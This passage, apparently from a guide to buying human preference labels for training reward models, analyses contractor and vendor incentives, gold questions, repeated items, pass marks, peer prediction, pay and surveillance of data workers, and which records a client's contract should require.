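The vendor sees which answer a contractor chose, but not how hard the contractor thought about it. Economists call this moral hazard. It arises when one party's effort mostly benefits another party, who cannot observe that effort directly.

The problem comes up again between the vendor and the client. Suppose Vendor X charges $3 per comparison, or $60,000 for 20,000 comparisons, and promises that a second person will review every label. If each review costs the vendor 50 cents, skipping them all saves $10,000, and the delivered file may look much the same. If being caught would cost the vendor $40,000 in profit on later orders, skipping the reviews is profitable when the chance of being caught is below one in four. A client can weaken this incentive by paying separately for each logged review. The vendor then gains nothing by skipping a review unless it also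 falsifies the log.

Many vendors depend heavily on a few customers. Silva found that a single client sometimes brings in between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. In 2024 Google ended a contract worth about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 jobs. Such a vendor has good reason to keep its client happy, which could mean checking carefully or keeping quiet about a bad batch. If the client also pushes the price down, the vendor can easily save money by cutting the checks the client can't see.

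### What each pay scheme rewards

Paying per task rewards speed. If a careful comparison takes four minutes and pays $1, a careful contractor earns $15 an hour, while one who skims and decides in a minute earns $60. Refusing to pay for wrong answers doesn't fix this. Even if the vendor knew the right answer to every comparison, a contractor clicking at random once a minute would get half right and earn $30 an hour.

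Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but gives people a reason to work slowly, so a vendor may add a time limit. If the vendor pays only for the allotted minutes, a tight limit pressures people to rush again. With a limit of two minutes per task, a contractor who takes four minutes on one earns half the advertised wage for that time. The client can avoid this by basing the limit on the times it recorded in the pilot.

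A bonus for passing checks rewards care only up to the pass mark. Contractors comfortably above it have little reason to improve, and those far below it may give up on the bonus.

Removing contractors who score below a threshold is a stronger threat than withholding a bonus, because they also lose future income. But some will be removed through bad luck. Consider a contractor who gives the expected answer 80% of the time, on a project that removes anyone scoring below 75%. If the vendor checks 20 labels, this contractor has about a one in five chance of being removed. With 100 checked labels, the chance is still about 9%. Whether the expected answer was a fair standard matters even more.

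### Paying for agreement

When a comparison has no known correct answer, a vendor may check a contractor's choice against a reviewer's or the majority's. This works fairly well if one response contains an obvious mistake. When the choice is a matter of taste, the check gives contractors a reason to report what they think the reviewer would choose.

Suppose reviewers choose the chatty answer 70% of the time on pairs like the two weather answers, where 60% of contractors sincerely prefer the plain one. A careful, honest contractor drawn at random will agree with the reviewer 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). Someone flipping a coin will agree 50% of the time, and someone who always picks the chatty answer to match the reviewer's taste will agree 70% of the time. If each match earns a 50-cent bonus, the honest contractor will average 23 cents per comparison, the coin-flipper 25 and the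 one who always picks the chatty answer 35. Removing contractors who agree less than 60% of the time would eliminate most of the honest ones and keep those who always pick the chatty answer.

The reward model then learns from the guesses. If everyone answered honestly, the plain answer would win 60 comparisons in 100 and lead by about 0.41 points. If a third of those who prefer it chose the chatty answer to please the reviewer, the plain answer would win only 40 and trail by about 0.41. The model would then reward the reviewers' taste over the contractors', even though neither had changed.

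Paying contractors to match the majority exaggerates the majority's view. If they work out that the plain answer is the popular one, 95 in 100 might choose it, just as they might under a clear rule. An auditor can't tell from high agreement alone whether contractors were following a rule or predicting the popular answer.

These figures show what agreement pay rewards, not how many contractors respond to it. The risk is greatest when contractors are asked for their own views, and in that case the client should forbid the vendor from basing pay or removal on agreement. Agreement is a more reasonable test when contractors apply a detailed rule, provided they can appeal to someone who will check their answers against the rule and not just against the reviewer's answer.

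### A model of effort and bonuses

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed bonuses with a principal-agent model, the standard economic tool for studying moral hazard. The company that wants labels (the principal) first announces how it will pay. The contractor (the agent) then chooses a commitment level, θ, which the company cannot see.

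In one version of the model, θ is the share of comparisons that the contractor treats carefully, and the contractor flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of careful readers would choose the plain answer, this contractor chooses it with probability

P(plain) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

With p = 0.73, as in the original weather example, the probability is 73% when θ is 1, 61.5% when θ is 0.5, and 50% when θ is 0. In another version, θ multiplies the difference between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores, so a less committed contractor responds more weakly to the same difference in quality.

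To check the contractor, the company hides n gold questions, which are comparisons with known answers, among the ordinary comparisons. It then estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the contractor's answers most probable. The contractor receives base pay W₀, plus a bonus W_b if the estimate reaches a pass mark, τ.

The contractor weighs the pay, w, against the effort:

U = G(w) − E(θ)

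G is the value of the pay to the contractor. Each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before, so the contractor dislikes risk and would rather have a guaranteed $100 than an even chance of $80 or $120. E is the burden of effort on the contractor, and each further step toward full attention adds at least as much burden as the last. The contractor accepts the job only if it looks at least as good as the alternatives.

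The contractor does best to raise θ until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus. Extra effort improves the chance of a bonus most near the pass mark, where one more correct answer could decide the result. Well above it, the contractor would almost certainly get the bonus anyway. Adding gold questions makes the estimate more accurate, so the contractor can pass safely with a smaller margin and puts in less effort.

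Liu and colleagues work through a simple case in which each gold question gives a noisy score with mean θ and standard deviation 1. Set the pass mark at 0.5, let the bonus be worth 1 to the contractor, and let effort cost rise steadily from 0 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1. Their formula for the contractor's choice then gives the following results:

| Gold questions | θ the contractor chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if θ had stayed at 0.735 |
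|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.735 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 0.666 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.602 | 2.1% | about 0.0001% |

The last column shows the ordinary statistical prediction for a contractor who ignored the test. The standard error of the estimate is 1/√n, so a fixed margin above the pass mark spans more standard errors as n grows, and the chance of failing falls exponentially. A contractor who adapts keeps a margin of only about √(log n) standard errors. In the table, that margin grows from 1.2 to 2.0 standard errors while the number of questions grows sixteenfold. The tail of a bell curve beyond √(log n) standard errors is proportional to 1/√(n log n), which is the rate in the paper's main result.

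The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants. But the mark then has to sit just below that level, so a contractor who does exactly what the company wants will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. Contractors who dislike this risk need higher pay to accept the job. Liu and colleagues proved that no pass-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate in every case.

Pay that rises in proportion to the contractor's average score does better than a pass-fail bonus when there are many checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each scheme leaves the company from the ideal of seeing effort directly. Under proportional pay, this gap shrinks at the rate 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and the paper proves that no other contract has a faster rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to about a quarter of its original size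 under proportional pay and to about 44% under a pass-fail bonus. The result doesn't settle which scheme is cheaper with only 20 checks.

Neither paper models a contractor who reads carefully and then enters the choice the reviewer is likely to make. In both, careless contractors answer at random or make choices that depend less on quality, and the company deals with contractors directly rather than through a vendor. Paying in proportion to the score is sensible for gold questions with clear answers, but if the score measures agreement with a reviewer, this also pays contractors for correctly guessing the reviewer's choice.

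### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is an attempt to reward honest judgment when nobody knows the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, and Dasgupta and Ghosh adapted it to crowdwork in 2013. In simplified form, the later scheme pays two contractors according to

(agreement on the same comparison) − (agreement on different comparisons)

The subtraction removes the reward for lazy habits. Two contractors who always click the left answer agree 100% of the time on both shared and unrelated comparisons, and two who flip coins agree 50% of the time on both, so none of them earn anything. If two contractors read carefully, 80% of people prefer one particular answer in each pair, and that answer is on the left half the time, then the contractors agree on 68% of shared comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²) but only 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.18.

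The main objection is that contractors can agree on something easier to see than quality. If two contractors always choose the longer answer, and it appears equally often on each side, they agree on every shared comparison and on half of the unrelated ones. They then earn 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest readers, for far less work. A tip in a chat channel or a common habit would be enough to cause this, even if no one conspired.

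The scheme also penalises unusual tastes. A careful contractor who prefers the less popular answer 80% of the time agrees with a typical colleague on 32% of shared comparisons and earns −0.18. Peer prediction is therefore better for finding factual mistakes, which attentive people can all notice, than for measuring how people's tastes differ.

### Evidence from survey interviewers

Survey researchers have studied these incentives for much longer. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) and the American Statistical Association (ASA). The evidence is mixed on whether paying interviewers per completed interview encourages them to make up data and hourly pay discourages it, as many researchers had supposed.

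Filter questions determine whether an interviewer has to ask follow-up questions, so an interviewer in a hurry could record the answer that avoids them. In one study of telephone interviewers, those paid per interview did this no more than those paid by the hour. In Germany, by contrast, face-to-face interviewers paid per interview recorded fewer names when asking about people's social networks than telephone interviewers paid by the hour. But supervisors also watched the telephone interviewers more closely, so pay may not explain the difference. A laboratory experiment that randomly assigned the pay scheme found no effect on real interviews, but when interviewers invented answers on request, the pay scheme was linked to how little those answers varied.

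There is less evidence on workload. In 1945, the psychologist Leo Crespi argued that long, repetitive or antagonistic questionnaires could make fabrication seem like the only practical way to finish the job. The task force still lists long questionnaires and complicated procedures among the risk factors, but it could not say which preventive measures work best.

It organised the risks with a model from research on financial crime, in which fraud requires pressure, an opportunity and a way to rationalise the act. For a preference contractor, low wages could create the pressure, missing records could create the opportunity, and unpaid hours could make cutting corners feel fair. Changing from task pay to hourly pay addresses only part of the problem.

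### Pay and conditions in data work

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists, but says that even these workers are easy to discard.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, which a branch of the union ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

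The same survey suggests that some people lack the time or knowledge to do the work properly. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The complaints in the report also include unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics. Workers who don't know how the vendor will score them have even more reason to guess what it wants.

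Job insecurity can also affect the labels. After Mercor cancelled her first project within days, Katya, the contractor in 凤凰网's report, received an offer one Sunday evening to evaluate chatbot conversations. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after signing. She feared losing this job too, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her last judgments that night may have been much less careful than her first, but a vendor that pays by output and keeps no session times could not detect this.

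Withheld pay is harder to judge from outside. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against outsourcing companies. But Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. The user said other workers had cheated, then protested when they lost their access and pay. Without a record of each rejection and the reason for it, an auditor can't tell a cheat from someone who honestly disagreed with a reviewer.

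Some of the companies have answered their critics. Appen told Silva that it had introduced new rates so that everyone earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said that it had made "meaningful investments" in working conditions, and that safeguards keep contractors' earnings at or above local minimum wages. It also said that a critical assessment by Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, was too subjective in key areas. Amazon pointed to supply chain standards that require safe conditions and respectful treatment. A minimum wage guarantee matters to workers, but a client can't tell from it whether the workers had time to read the answers.

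None of this evidence measures the quality of preference labels. The survey covered only American workers, and the organisations behind it campaign on their behalf, so its percentages may not hold for a particular vendor. A client can test whether time limits affect label quality by randomly giving contractors in the pilot either a two-minute or a five-minute limit. If those with more time catch more of the factual errors planted by the client, the shorter limit saves money but makes the labels less accurate.

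### Records and rights to put in the contract

The contract should require the vendor to supply the following with the labels, at no extra charge and in a standard format:

| Record or right | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A stable code for each contractor, kept across batches and projects | Does one person's habit run through many labels? Did a few people produce most of the file? |
| Start and finish times for each comparison | Did the contractor have time to read? Do choices change late in a session? |
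| Every version of the instructions, with dates, including training material and chat announcements | Did a label follow the rule in force at the time? |
| The original label beside every later change or removal, with the reason and a reviewer code | Does high agreement come from the contractors or from the vendor's editing? |
| The names of subcontractors and the labels each supplied | Did quality change when the work moved? Do two vendors share a workforce? |
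| Random assignment of comparisons to contractors | Do contractors judge differently, or did they just receive different comparisons? |
| Pay rates, time limits and rejection rules, with dates | Did choices shift when the incentives changed? |
| The right to back-check | Does an independent person, or the same contractor on a second attempt, make the same choice? |

The log of removed labels can change an auditor's view of a delivery. For example, Vendor Y might deliver 20,000 labels, 90% of which agree with its reviewers, while the log shows that it first discarded another 4,000, of which only 40% agreed. Agreement across all 24,000 would then be about 82%. The discarded labels may have been careless, or they may have come from people with different tastes, and the client needs those labels to find out.

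Stable codes help only if each code belongs to one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work. The link between code and person can also break if a subcontractor gives all its staff a single login.

A back-check is an independent repeat of part of the work. Survey organisations often recontact 5% to 15% of the original sample, according to DeMatteis and colleagues, and the US Census Bureau aims to do so within two weeks, before people forget. Organisations usually check a random selection plus cases that already look suspicious. The task force recommends assigning back-checks to people who are not supervisors or have no part in the project, because a supervisor who has fabricated data could otherwise hide it. The equivalent for labels is a team the client hires itself, separate from the vendor's reviewers.

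For the invented order, 5% to 15% is 2,000 to 6,000 comparisons, or 10 to 30 per contractor. This is enough to compare the two vendors but not to judge individual contractors on matters of taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully committed contractor from a less committed one. Three public datasets with many close calls required 100 to 500 labels per contractor, even on optimistic assumptions, while a fourth with clearer choices required far fewer. A client that could afford this much checking could pay the experts to label the data instead, though their labels would also need checking. Giving the same contractor some comparisons twice is often more informative.

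The vendor should hand over the records with each batch rather than on request, because a right to inspect them is of little use if the vendor closes. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the liquidation of one of the best-known labelling companies.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Keeping detailed records of labels also means keeping detailed records of how people work. In October 2026 the European Centre for Digital Rights (noyb) filed complaints in four countries about tracking on Outlier, which has about 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few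 seconds. A research group found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and a video of their face.

*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reported a further allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Scale AI rejected the complaints and said that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

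An audit needs much less than this. Two timestamps per comparison show whether someone had time to read, and advertising trackers add nothing. Some survey interviewing software logs keystrokes, but a contractor who only chooses between two answers types very little. The client doesn't need names or faces either. The vendor can give the client codes and keep the list that links them to people, and an independent auditor can check a sample of identities without passing them on. Even coded records may count as personal data under European law, so the contract should limit who can see them and set a deadline for deleting them.

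Contractors should know about all of this before they accept the work. Telling them may also improve the labels. Survey organisations tell interviewers that they will check some of their work, but not when, because expecting a check may deter cheating. The contract should also let contractors talk to the auditor despite their non-disclosure agreements, since they may be the only people who know what a supervisor told them to do.

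Vendors also want secrecy, because a client that learns who the best contractors are could hire them directly, and a competitor could copy a vendor's prices or its network of subcontractors. Clients, in turn, worry that their own information will leak through vendors. Silva notes that Google quickly cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, reportedly to keep Google's data and strategy away from Meta. Replacing contractors' names with codes protects their privacy and makes it harder for clients to hire them away. An auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect pay rates and subcontracts without showing them to the client.

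The logs of changed and removed labels deserve less protection, because the client can't interpret the delivery without them. If a vendor insists its review process is a trade secret, the client can ask it to deliver a random tenth of the comparisons unreviewed. Comparing those 2,000 labels from each vendor with the other 18,000 would show how much the review changes, without revealing how it works.

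## Checking contractors with gold questions and repeated items

Once labels start arriving, clients can look for contractors who aren't reading the answers. Timing records reveal the fastest ones, but a contractor can also leave a comparison open for four minutes and then choose at random. Clients mix test items in with the ordinary work to catch contractors who do this.

### Gold questions, instructed checks and repeats

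A gold question, as in the bonus model, has a known right answer. For example, a contractor might choose between two answers that give the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C and 80°C. An instructed check contains an order that anyone who reads it can follow, such as "select the first option". A repeated item is a comparison the contractor has already judged, shown again so the client can check whether the choice stays the same.

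Survey researchers use many versions of the instructed check. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) gathered nine survey datasets, eight of which included checks. One survey told people to type the word "government", and another asked whether they agreed that "I am not reading the questions in this survey". These checks catch only some inattention and make surveys longer. Researchers who ask people to judge AI-written text seem to use them much less. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that only 6% of papers reported filtering their data with attention checks or similar steps.

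The three kinds of item catch different people. Suppose the client puts the right answer on each side equally often, makes it the longer one half the time, and swaps the two answers when it repeats a pair. The expected scores are then roughly:

| Contractor | Instructed checks passed | Gold questions right | Repeats with the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the left answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
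| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reads carefully but has unusual tastes | nearly all | nearly all on facts, few on taste | most |

Repeated items don't catch contractors who consistently use a shortcut or misread a term. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look very reliable, whatever the client meant by the word. A gold question can expose either problem, but only if the shortcut or misreading leads to the wrong answer on that pair.

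*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a test that suits contractors who give their own views. A vendor's contractors in five countries supplied its preference labels, with instructions to rely only on personal opinion. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay. One response was an essay, and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. People with very different tastes would all pick the essay if they had read the prompt.

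These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks. The project removed anyone who failed two, and no group of 500 contractors could start the main work until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests. But each contractor did only ten training tasks, or about one test per person, so the two-failure rule could catch only people who happened to get more than one. The project removed over 350 people in all, using these tests and other checks, such as audits of contractors' written reasons for their choices.

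### Which comparisons make good gold questions

Liu and colleagues, whose paper on golden questions also contains the model of bonus pay, say that a gold question must have a nearly certain answer and must look like the rest of the work.

Gold questions should have answers that careful people agree on, because a close call barely distinguishes a careful contractor from one who is guessing. If careful people split 55 to 45 on a pair, a careful contractor gives the expected answer 55% of the time and a contractor who flips a coin gives it 50% of the time. If they split 95 to 5, the gap is 45 points. Gold questions should also look like the other items, because a contractor who can spot them can concentrate on them and rush everything else, and the score then measures effort only on the gold questions.

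To find suitable pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model that already exists. For each pair, the model gives a probability P that people would prefer answer A, and its certainty is

c = 2 × |P − 1/2|

The certainty c is 0 when the model gives the two responses equal chances of being preferred, and 1 when it gives one of them all the probability. The client ranks its unlabelled comparisons by c and takes those with the highest values. The weather pair, with P = 0.73, has a certainty of only 0.46, so it would be a poor candidate.

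They tested the idea on six public preference datasets. On the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most confident, it agreed with the recorded choice more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. These figures are somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets, and the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer from another.

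Even 90% agreement is too low for a gold set. If two of 20 gold answers are wrong, a contractor who makes no mistakes scores 18. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the model's candidates, and a client should treat that step as compulsory.

### Gold questions against instructed checks

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each of 90 contractors picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

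For 45 of the contractors, the checks were gold questions on which a reward model put the probability of the expected choice above 0.9999. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a lead of more than 9 points. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The researchers then compared how people did on the seven remaining pairs:

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
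|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good contractors, but their experiment is too small to establish this. One pair out of seven is worth 14 points of a person's accuracy, so the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a pair per person. If every answer is independent and about half of each group passed, which would make the comparison about as precise as it could be, that difference has a standard error of more than 5 points. The evidence that people who pass gold questions do better work than people who fail them is stronger, since the 11.1-point gap is about three standard errors on the same assumptions.

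The instructed checks may also have been unusually bad. In one published example, the task was to pick the safer response, but the added sentence told people to choose a response that explains how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, so a careful person who stuck to the task would have failed the check. All seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment didn't show whether either check predicts how people handle pairs that are hard to judge.

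### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the client gives each contractor 20 gold questions and requires 16 correct answers. Someone who is right 90% of the time will still fail about 4% of the time through bad luck. Someone who is right 70% of the time will pass about 24% of the time, and a coin-flipper less than 1% of the time. Other pass marks give different trade-offs:

| Pass mark | Right 90% of the time, but fails | Right 70% of the time, but passes | Flips a coin, but passes |
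|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 4.3% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 17 of 20 | 13.3% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 40 of 50 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 0.001% |

Suppose the fictional delivery's 200 contractors include 160 who are right 90% of the time, 30 who are right 70% of the time, and 10 who answer at random. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, the client can expect to remove all or nearly all of those who answer at random, about 23 of the 30 weaker contractors, and about 7 of the 160 good ones. Each person supplies 200 labels, so the client loses about 1,400 labels from good contractors and keeps about 1,400 from the 7 or so weaker contractors it failed to remove.

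Raising the pass mark to 17 would leave only about 3 of the weaker contractors, but it would remove 21 good ones. Good contractors far outnumber weaker ones, so even a small failure rate removes many of them. Asking each contractor 20 questions already adds 4,000 judgments, a tenth of the client's order. Asking 50 would make it less likely that weaker contractors stay or good ones are removed, but it would add a quarter to everyone's workload.

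Very short tests are much worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a labelling project on anti-immigrant TikTok comments that required contractors to score at least 80% on its instructed checks. One contractor had only three checks, got two right and lost the job. Reaching 80% on three checks requires passing all of them, and someone who passes each check 95% of the time would miss at least one about 14% of the time.

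A sensible client therefore treats a low score as a reason to look more closely. It might give everyone who scores between 13 and 16 another 30 questions before deciding. Gold scores are more reliable for comparing vendors than for judging individuals. If contractors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each vendor has 100 contractors, each vendor's average has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The comparison is fair only if neither vendor has removed its low scorers, so the client also needs the scores of contractors who left.

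### Asking the same contractor twice

When a comparison has no right answer, the client can check a contractor by asking them to judge it again. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring in *How Humans Help LLMs*. It compares the contractor's answers with each other, so it doesn't penalize people whose tastes differ from an expert's.

Their model is the earlier one of careful judgments mixed with coin flips, with η in place of θ for the careful share. Even a careful person sometimes changes their mind, and a quantity δ measures how often: a careful repeat matches the original choice with probability 1 − δ/2. The chance that the two choices match is then

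P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With expert checking, the chance that the contractor and expert agree is

P(agreement) = 1/2 + ηc̄/2

c̄ measures how strongly the contractor and the expert prefer the same answers. It is 1 if both would always choose the same answer, and close to 0 if most pairs are close calls. On a pair where both would choose the plain weather answer 73% of the time, c̄ is only 4 × 0.23² ≈ 0.21, and even a completely careful contractor would agree with the expert just 61% of the time.

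These formulas give the number of items a client needs to distinguish a contractor who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time. The table allows about a 10% risk of mistaking either contractor for the other.

| Method | Match if always careful | Match if careful 80% of the time | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs where opinion splits 73–27 | 60.6% | 58.5% | about 3,500 |
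| Expert, on pairs where opinion splits 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 115 |
| Repeats, if careful people match 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 65 |
| Repeats, if careful people match 90% of the time | 90% | 82% | about 120 |
| Repeats, if careful people match 68% of the time | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,100 |

Simple agreement with an expert is an inefficient test, so close calls can take far more than the 100 to 500 labels an ideal expert test would need. Repeated items require far fewer labels if careful people rarely change their minds, but Liu and colleagues assumed this and simulated the results rather than asking anyone to label the same pair twice.

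People may change their minds much more often than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. If they were all careful, the last row of the table applies, and a contractor in the fictional order would have to repeat more comparisons than the entire job contains. The number needed is probably smaller, because some of the changes may have come from carelessness, and people could also call two responses about the same. They were more consistent, at 73.9%, when they had first called one response "much better", so a client should mainly repeat comparisons like these.

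With only 20 repeated items per contractor, a client can still identify contractors who choose at random, since they will repeat their earlier choice only about 10 times, but it can't reliably identify those who are careless a fifth of the time. The client should wait at least several days before repeating an item, because a contractor who remembers the first choice may copy it.

### Easy questions

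Gold questions have clear answers, so they test contractors only on the easy part of the job. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) examined records from a large search company's labelling platform and found very little difference between good and poor workers on the easier tasks, but good workers did significantly better on the harder ones. A contractor may therefore score high on gold questions and still do poorly on harder tasks.

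Many pairs in a preference dataset are hard to judge. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), contractors disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs in one public dataset, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which people had only slight preferences or none. If the fictional client picks its gold questions from the tenth of pairs with the clearest answers, a contractor could read just enough to get those right and guess on the rest, and gold questions alone would never reveal it.

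The client can make some gold questions harder while keeping the correct choice clear. For example, it could take two good answers of similar length and put a wrong date in the middle of one, so that a contractor has to read the whole answer to find the error. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that a gold set used as an entry test should cover the different kinds of question in the job. For a chatbot, this means including code, medical questions and creative writing as well as facts that are easy to look up.

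### Whose answers count as gold

Whoever decides which answers are right can bring their own values into the test. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that testing contractors against the designers' own labels makes sense when their job is to extend the designers' judgments to new cases. If contractors are supposed to represent the public, there is no reason to expect them to agree with the designers, or even with each other. This objection is weaker for items like the essay test, which check only whether someone read the prompt.

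Even a few gold questions about taste can fail many contractors who don't share the client's taste. Suppose 15 of the 20 gold questions concern facts and 5 concern how warm an answer should be. Every contractor gets 95% of the factual questions right. On the other five, contractors who share the client's taste give the expected answer 80% of the time, and the rest give it 20% of the time. With a pass mark of 16, about 2% of those who share the client's taste fail, compared with about 58% of the rest.

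If 80 of the 200 contractors are in the second group, only about 33 of them remain after the test, along with 117 of the other 120. The second group's share of the workforce falls from 40% to 22%, although everyone was equally careful. The reward model then learns a narrower range of tastes, and the remaining contractors agree with one another more, which might look like an improvement in quality.

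The TikTok project shows how this can happen. A second contractor passed the instructed checks but agreed very little with colleagues on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. The project excluded this person too, leaving six of the eight candidates to make the labels. The contractor may have misunderstood the question, but people also disagree sincerely about what counts as a negative portrayal.

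Asking several experts helps identify contested items. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three experts rated each gold item separately, and any rating between their lowest and highest counted as correct. This avoids punishing people for reasonable disagreement, but if the experts give 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, random ratings will count as correct 80% of the time. When contractors choose between two answers, a disagreement among the experts makes both choices acceptable, so the item can't test anyone. The client should remove it from the gold set but still have contractors label it, because the reward model has to learn about contested pairs. The client should also choose experts with different backgrounds, since three people from the same team may agree only because they share the same assumptions.

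The client can also check how much removing contractors changes the result. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), contractors graded search results, some of which contained an obviously off-topic document as a check. A separate team excluded one person, for reasons unrelated to the two measures the study was comparing. Restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. A client that removes 40 people should make the same comparison and expect a larger change.

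### When a reward model picks the test

Choosing gold questions with a reward model is circular. The model was trained on earlier contractors' choices, so its most confident predictions reflect whatever those contractors had in common. If they liked long answers, the model will be confident about many pairs in which one answer is much longer. New contractors who prefer the shorter answers in those pairs will fail the check, and the next reward model will be trained on the choices of those who passed.

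High agreement on public datasets does not rule this out, because the people who labelled those datasets may have had the same habit. In the Prolific experiment, too, a reward model trained on the same dataset helped select the pairs with clear answers. The client can reduce the problem by having experts answer the candidate questions without seeing the model's choice. It should also count how often the longer answer is correct. If the longer answer is correct in 17 of 20 gold questions, someone who always picks it scores 17 and passes.

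### How contractors find the gold questions

Gold questions are expensive to write, so clients reuse them, and contractors can learn to recognise them. In 2018, Checco, Bates and Demartini's *All That Glitters Is Gold* described how a group of workers could do this. Their later *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* presents the full system, in which a browser plug-in sends task information to a shared server that identifies likely gold questions. Randomising the questions or generating them with a program doesn't prevent this detection.

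Contractors could easily identify gold questions in the fictional order, even without software. Each ordinary comparison goes to one person, so any comparison that two contractors have seen must be a test. If the client has 40 gold questions and gives each person 20 of them at random, two people who compare notes will find about 10 in common. With 100 gold questions, the top of the range Liu and colleagues recommend, they would find about 4, and with 400 about 1. People who already trade advice in chat channels could easily pool what they find.

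The client should therefore replace each gold question after a few weeks. It should also send some ordinary comparisons to several contractors, so that contractors who see the same comparison can't conclude that it is a test. The extra labels also show how much contractors differ. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions the option of having experts check selected answers as the work comes in. Contractors then have no fixed set of questions to share, but the client has to keep paying the experts.

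Contractors who identify the gold questions don't necessarily do worse work. In Checco and colleagues' experiment, people who used a system for detecting gold questions spent more time on the suspected ones but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Their gold scores are still a poor guide to the rest of their labels, because they took more care over the gold questions.

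### Agreement and shared mistakes

Many clients judge a delivery by how often contractors agree with each other, which requires no gold answers but measures only how similar their choices are. Suppose one answer in each pair contains a mistake, and each contractor independently picks the correct answer 80% of the time. Two contractors then agree on 68% of pairs, like the careful readers in the peer prediction example. If a confident tone misleads them and they pick the correct answer only 20% of the time, they still agree on 68% of pairs, and kappa is also unchanged.

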